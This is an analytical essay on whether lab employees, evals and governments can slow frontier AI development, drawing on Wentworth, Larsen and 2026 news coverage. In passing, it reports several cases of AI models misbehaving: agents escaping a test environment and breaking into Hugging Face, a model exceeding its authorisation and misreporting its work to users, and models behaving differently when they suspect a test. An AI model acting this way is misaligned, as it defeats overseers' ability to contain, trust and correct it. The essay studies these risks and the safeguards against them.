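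The employees who signed the open letter were not yet asking for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that they "don't want a pause". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, considers this a strength, because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the risk was or whether it was time to slow down. He also quotes Andrew Trask's estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. In 2023, more than 90% of OpenAI's staff had threatened to resign. A request to the government signed by a small share of staff puts far less pressure on an employer, especially when the employer agrees with it, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed this one.

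In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction. His post announcing it got 159 million views (Newton, 2026, *The AI safety vibe shift*). Within days, the heads of leading labs were calling for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). The timing suggests that his resignation influenced them, but the discussion had probably begun before he left. In his reply to Amodei's first essay on pacing, Altman described the subject as a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

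One clear slowdown is better explained by a security breach than by staff concern. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The employees' statement cannot have caused the pause, because Mowshowitz, writing the day after it came out, already mentions a podcast in which Altman said that OpenAI had partly halted work to deal with misalignment. Shah had predicted in 2022 that people would take the risk more seriously as AGI became more visceral to them, and the break-in had that effect.

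By November the concern had grown. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* and reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some wanted to stop training new ones. Several felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would choose profit over safety. If those employees are right, worry among staff does not spread to executives as easily as Larsen hoped, at least in a company a hundred times the size he had in mind.

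Anthropic's delay to pretraining became public at about the same time, but the report did not cause that either, because a company spokesperson already mentions the delay in the report. Months of argument inside Anthropic may have contributed, and Amodei was a signatory in July, but nobody has shown that staff concern produced this delay or any other. The sceptic rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, points out that the labs kept releasing stronger models after everyone had agreed about pacing, and advises ignoring what they say about risk. That advice is too dismissive of a company that did stop some of its work, but the post is a fair warning against treating signatures as proof of delay.

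There is better evidence that employees change how their companies talk and what they promise. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "pacing". Within months, the heads of both companies were using it. Amodei describes another kind of influence in his second essay. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz thinks the effect is usually good, but notes that candidates may name whatever they expect Anthropic to like. Amodei also has an obvious interest in people believing this. If his claim is true, though, it supports Wentworth, because only a few people are needed, each telling a particular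 company one specific thing.

Employees who speak up can also lose their jobs. OpenAI fired Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni in the autumn, and the three warned its oversight committees that their former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Dent (2026) reported the dispute on 9 October in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. This is only the researchers' account, but fear of dismissal would weaken Larsen's approach in particular, because it relies on ordinary employees taking bad news to the leadership.

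A day earlier, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had made a very different appeal to lab researchers, many of whom he had trained or influenced. Bengio (2026), *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, asked them to quit. This is broad outreach with a specific request, so it meets half of Wentworth's test. It is also in tension with Shah's advice to join the labs' safety teams, and with Larsen's story, which depends on someone careful being present when the graph turns upwards.

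Wentworth's approach still looks like the better default for an outsider with limited time. Larsen's has more to offer people who already work at a lab, because they know their colleagues and will be there when an unforeseen decision comes up. But by July 2026, many of the decision-makers an outsider would sensibly target had signed the employees' statement, including Amodei, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. They accepted that the world might need to buy time, but said that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own.

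## Whether labs and governments can hold back

Wentworth thought a large lab would struggle to act sensibly even if it had no rivals, and he gave Larsen a model of why.

### How organisations lose their judgement

In Wentworth's model, the wishes of individual employees matter less as a company grows, and incentives matter more. Management has little control over these incentives, which are much the same at every large company.

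As a firm grows from ten people to a thousand, colleagues lose track of each other's work and can no longer tell whether it is useful. Pay rises and promotions then go to people whose work has value that is easy to show. Wentworth's example is Google, where engineers build new features that meet promotion criteria and neglect bugs whose harm is hard to measure. Quick feedback can prevent this in some businesses, such as trading firms, where a bad idea soon loses money.

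Middle managers then make things worse, because they control much of what everyone else sees. Those who hide bad news and pass on good news tend to get promoted, whether or not they filter the news deliberately. Eventually these habits become part of the culture. People who did well under the old rules resist new ones, and newcomers copy the people around them.

Wentworth concluded that organisations of more than about 100 people are almost never sane, however able their employees are. He thought reform was possible but rare, because hardly anyone understands how to do it. More often a new organisation replaces the old one, or a competent unit outgrows its parent.

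Wentworth's figure of 100 is a rule of thumb, for which he offered no data. When Larsen guessed that OpenAI had about a hundred employees, Wentworth could treat it as a borderline case, and an easier one if it consisted of small independent teams. OpenAI now has more than 10,000 people, far above 100. Replacing a lab also works badly in a race. OpenAI, for example, carried on after Anthropic's founders left.

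Larsen replied that a lab could behave well without a new culture. People there might keep chasing promotions, but if they knew that leaking a model's weights or training too large a model would kill everyone, each would have a selfish reason to prevent it. Larsen called this opinion uninformed and did not hold it firmly.

Larsen's argument works for a danger that everyone recognises and agrees is lethal. Lab leaders in 2026 accept that there is a serious risk, but they have not agreed on a point beyond which training kills everyone. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so he accepts Larsen's logic but thinks someone could. If Wentworth is right about middle managers, executives may also be the last to find out that nobody can.

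### Evals and the pressure to pass them

Wentworth's main example of a failure that is hard to avoid involved an eval, a set of tests that one team at a lab writes and a model must pass before release. Every other team then stands to gain publicity, and perhaps pay or promotion, when its product passes. Even if nobody sets out to cheat, teams try many changes and keep those that raise the score, and some of those will raise it without improving the model.

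Wentworth said the classic solution is to keep the organisation below ten people, so that everyone has enough context to notice the problem. A larger lab can design robust evals, keep them secret, and reward people for holding back a model that fails or for finding a new way to make a model fail. Wentworth thought all of these measures were unreliable. A team learns something about a secret test each time its model fails, and a bonus for restraint has to be weighed against everything a release would earn. He did think it helps a bit if everyone knows about the problem and looks out for it.

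Larsen added that the problem gets worse when several labs rely on the same evals to coordinate, because then nobody has the context to spot gaming. He expected tests of a model's capabilities to hold up better than tests of whether it behaves well, though labs would be under pressure to game the capability tests too.

A clear case of tuning to a test came in April 2025, when Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. That version reached second place. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. No safety decision depended on that ranking, but a lab has even more to gain from passing a test when a release depends on the result.

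Wentworth and Larsen did not discuss whether the model itself might recognise the test. During safety tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. A model that behaves well only because it has noticed the test can pass even if no one at the lab games the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this "eval-awareness" and whether test results carry over to real use. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, simulates their deployment, and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour.

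Outside assessors come closer to fixing the problem Wentworth saw. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations that study AI models (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) would work on site. The rules cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and what the assessors may publish. Anthropic has begun something similar. A small group with inside knowledge and no promotion to win might notice gaming that an ordinary employee would miss or ignore. But the company still decides whether to let them in. That is a good reason for Amodei to want a law that gives such assessors roughly the same access as an employee.

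### The release OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it told users about the work it had done, as IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports. The decision runs against Wentworth's model, on which one would expect a very large lab to find some way past its own tests.

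This is very close to the Magma story in *Ways to buy time* (2022), except that OpenAI's own staff raised the alarm. It is the best evidence so far that *Ways to buy time* was right about evals, and it counts against the strongest reading of Wentworth's claim.

It was also a fairly easy case. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited only weeks for an upgrade. The decision concerned one product at one lab, whereas Larsen and colleagues had hoped for a wider slowdown. A model that successfully games a test appears to pass it normally, so one failure is weak evidence about how many other models deserved to pass.

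Cancelling a release also leaves the lab with a trained model that it can use internally. On the day the news broke, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an earlier check. Labs would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a full "safety case", an argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. An argument is harder to game than a score, but for now the person judging it usually works for the lab.

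### Publishing less

Wentworth thought it would be easier to get a lab to stop publishing capabilities research, the one decision Larsen already wanted from OpenAI. Publications are public, so outsiders can tell if a lab breaks a promise to stop.

The leading labs have since become much more secretive. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used, citing both competition and safety. Larsen got a good part of what he wanted, but probably more because of the competitive incentives that Wentworth distrusted than because of worry about x-risk.

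The drawback is that outsiders can no longer tell how fast the labs are moving. Labs rarely share their records of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released Anthropic's record in response to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published OpenAI's in November.

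Pachocki suggested "common limits", under which each lab would promise not to go beyond a certain level of loss, or of some other measure, until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This is the kind of capability test that Larsen expected to hold up better. Kaplan likes the idea but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. For example, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a lab could stay within the limit while making its models much better at writing code.

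### How far ahead the careful labs are

In 2022, Larsen and colleagues guessed that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were more than six months ahead of less safety-conscious competitors. If the careful labs slow down and a careless one overtakes them, the delay may do more harm than good. Larsen considered this the strongest argument against buying time.

The authors answered that most of the danger came from having no solution to alignment. They were therefore willing to accept a higher chance that someone careless would build AGI, or fail to use the solution, in return for a better chance that a solution would exist. They also preferred to slow the whole field, because slowing only the most receptive lab could easily backfire.

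By late 2026, the lead was not obviously longer. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei estimated that American labs are only a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far models that anyone can download lag behind the best publicly available closed models. He took each open model's score on a common index and looked up when a closed model had first reached it. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind at its release on 4 November, but the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports a wider gap of six to seven months in hacking ability.

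These figures measure different gaps. Amodei compares companies and countries, while Raschka compares public releases and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Neither measures the gap the 2022 authors worried about, between careful and careless developers. A lab's country, or whether it releases its models openly, does not establish how careful it is.

Still, the figures give some idea of how much delay a lab can accept. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, Amodei said that if America were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that, or a quarter, on safety. He thought export controls were the best way to create such a lead, though they might not work. A quarter of the 6 to 12 months he now describes is about six weeks to three months. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining is at the bottom of that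 range, but it probably used up much less of the lead, because the modelled effect on capabilities is only days.

A worried lab may still decide against stopping on its own. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated the reasoning with hypothetical numbers. A lab that thinks there is an 80% chance of things going well if it builds the technology first, and a 60% chance if a rival does, would see stopping alone as a bad bet.

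But if every lab believes it is the careful one, they can all reason this way and continue, even if they would all prefer that everyone stopped. The calculation also assumes that the lab's own efforts do not make its rivals go faster. Mowshowitz thinks they do. Amodei hopes Anthropic's good practices will spread to other companies in a "Race to the Top", but Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also drawing them into a race to superintelligence. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies it. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

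### One project instead of several

Larsen's more drastic remedy for racing was to merge the major AGI projects. He accepted that a merged project would be able to build AGI sooner, but thought it would build it later.

Suppose two labs could each build AGI in 24 months, and each would do so at once for fear of the other. Together they might be able to build it in 20. If the next competitor needs 30 months, the merged project can spend ten months on safety and still finish first, so AGI arrives six months later than without the merger. But if the next competitor needs only 22 months, the merger brings AGI forward by two months.

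The idea therefore depends on a long lead over whoever is left out, which the leading American labs do not currently seem to have. The idea also conflicts with Wentworth's model, because the merged lab would be even larger and have no competitor to replace it if it went wrong. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

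### AI 2040: Plan A

Larsen later helped write a plan that puts governments in charge of the delay. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario that it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. Without decisive action, superintelligence would arrive in 2030, but in the scenario the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down and it arrives in 2040.

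The deal regulates the giant data centres that train and run AI, and it deliberately slows the development of better algorithms. Computing power keeps growing, so AI still improves, but mostly through extra hardware. The deal also requires AI research to be public, which is nearly the opposite of what Larsen asked of OpenAI in 2023. Larsen wanted secrecy then because it makes it harder for a rival to catch up, but the deal is between two governments that distrust each other and need to see what the other is doing.

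One critic on LessWrong argued that this leaves the most dangerous route open, because if researchers can still talk freely, somebody will probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. The critic wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI knowledge, security clearances for researchers, and Chinese officials stationed in American labs and American officials in Chinese ones. The critic thought such rules could work because the American government has long restricted what experts may publish about radar and nuclear weapons.

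A reply pointed out that Plan A makes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. One of the authors added that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, but was open to a stricter version if there was the political will and a way to limit the harm. Another commenter asked how a secretive deal would survive such a discovery, since both governments would know the algorithm and each could run it without telling the other. The critic could reply only that any delay has value, and admitted to having skimmed the scenario.

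Much depends on whether a small group could make such a discovery. One commenter thought this unlikely, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. A more worrying objection is that Plan A lets hardware accumulate while it suppresses algorithms, so any breakthrough that still happened would have far more machines to run on. Another participant preferred to restrict computing power and let algorithms improve, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. This approach looks safer against a surprise discovery, but governments would have to give up the data centres they are now competing to build.

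### Whether to pause now

By December 2026, the debate had shifted to whether AI research should stop while governments negotiate. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes careful developers can make the risks very small. He still wants the United States to seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls, and he welcomes a new hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents.

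Lifland, responding for the AI Futures Project, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. He thinks the United States should then try very hard to negotiate a deal such as Plan A. If that fails because China is determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume development as slowly as it can without losing the race, and look for ways to slow China down.

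Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security improve to match. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Wentworth's point about publishing supports Lifland. A rule works better when violations are easy to see, and inspectors can measure computing power more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe enough. Amodei's rule requires a test that labs have reason to game. Both want the government to be able to block dangerous models, though Lifland expects its judgements to be contested because the science of assessing AI risk is so immature.

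A pause also has a serious drawback. If China keeps developing AI during the talks, America loses about a month of its lead for every month of negotiation, and after half a year it might have nothing left to bargain with. Lifland accepts this gamble because he thinks making the risk from AI very small requires many years of slowdown. Amodei seems to expect a much shorter domestic slowdown to be enough. But he estimates America's lead at 6 to 12 months, so if alignment needs even two more years, America cannot provide that time without China's agreement.
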